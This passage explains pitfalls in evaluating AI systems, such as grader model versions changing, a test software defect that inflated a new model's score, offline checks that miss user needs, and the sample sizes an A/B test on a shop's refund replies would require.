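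The grader can change too. AI Engineer, which organises conferences for developers, summarises a 2025 talk about a team that had not fixed the version of the model behind its grader. When the model changed, the same test case could get a different verdict. A company can reduce this risk by fixing the version where the vendor allows it and checking the grader against expert labels again whenever the version changes.

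A rise in the score may also come from a fault in the test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, who works at Anthropic, found what looked like a large gain for a new model and nearly sent the result to the company's researchers. The records showed that the new model tended to limit the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared after he fixed the software.

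Even a sound evaluation measures only what the experts thought of. In the case from the 2025 talk, the relevance checks looked fine before launch, but users complained afterwards. The checks had given too much weight to keywords and too little to whether a product met the user's request. OpenAI says that for products used by customers, evaluations don't replace A/B tests. The shop could compare two versions of its system by how many customers have to write again about the same refund.

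To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat messages from 20% to 17%, the shop would need about 2,600 replies from each version, which would take more than five months at 1,000 refund requests a month. The shop can therefore use its own evaluation for the weekly choices between versions and save live experiments for a few large changes. Some results take even longer to appear, such as whether customers who received an AI reply buy from the shop again.
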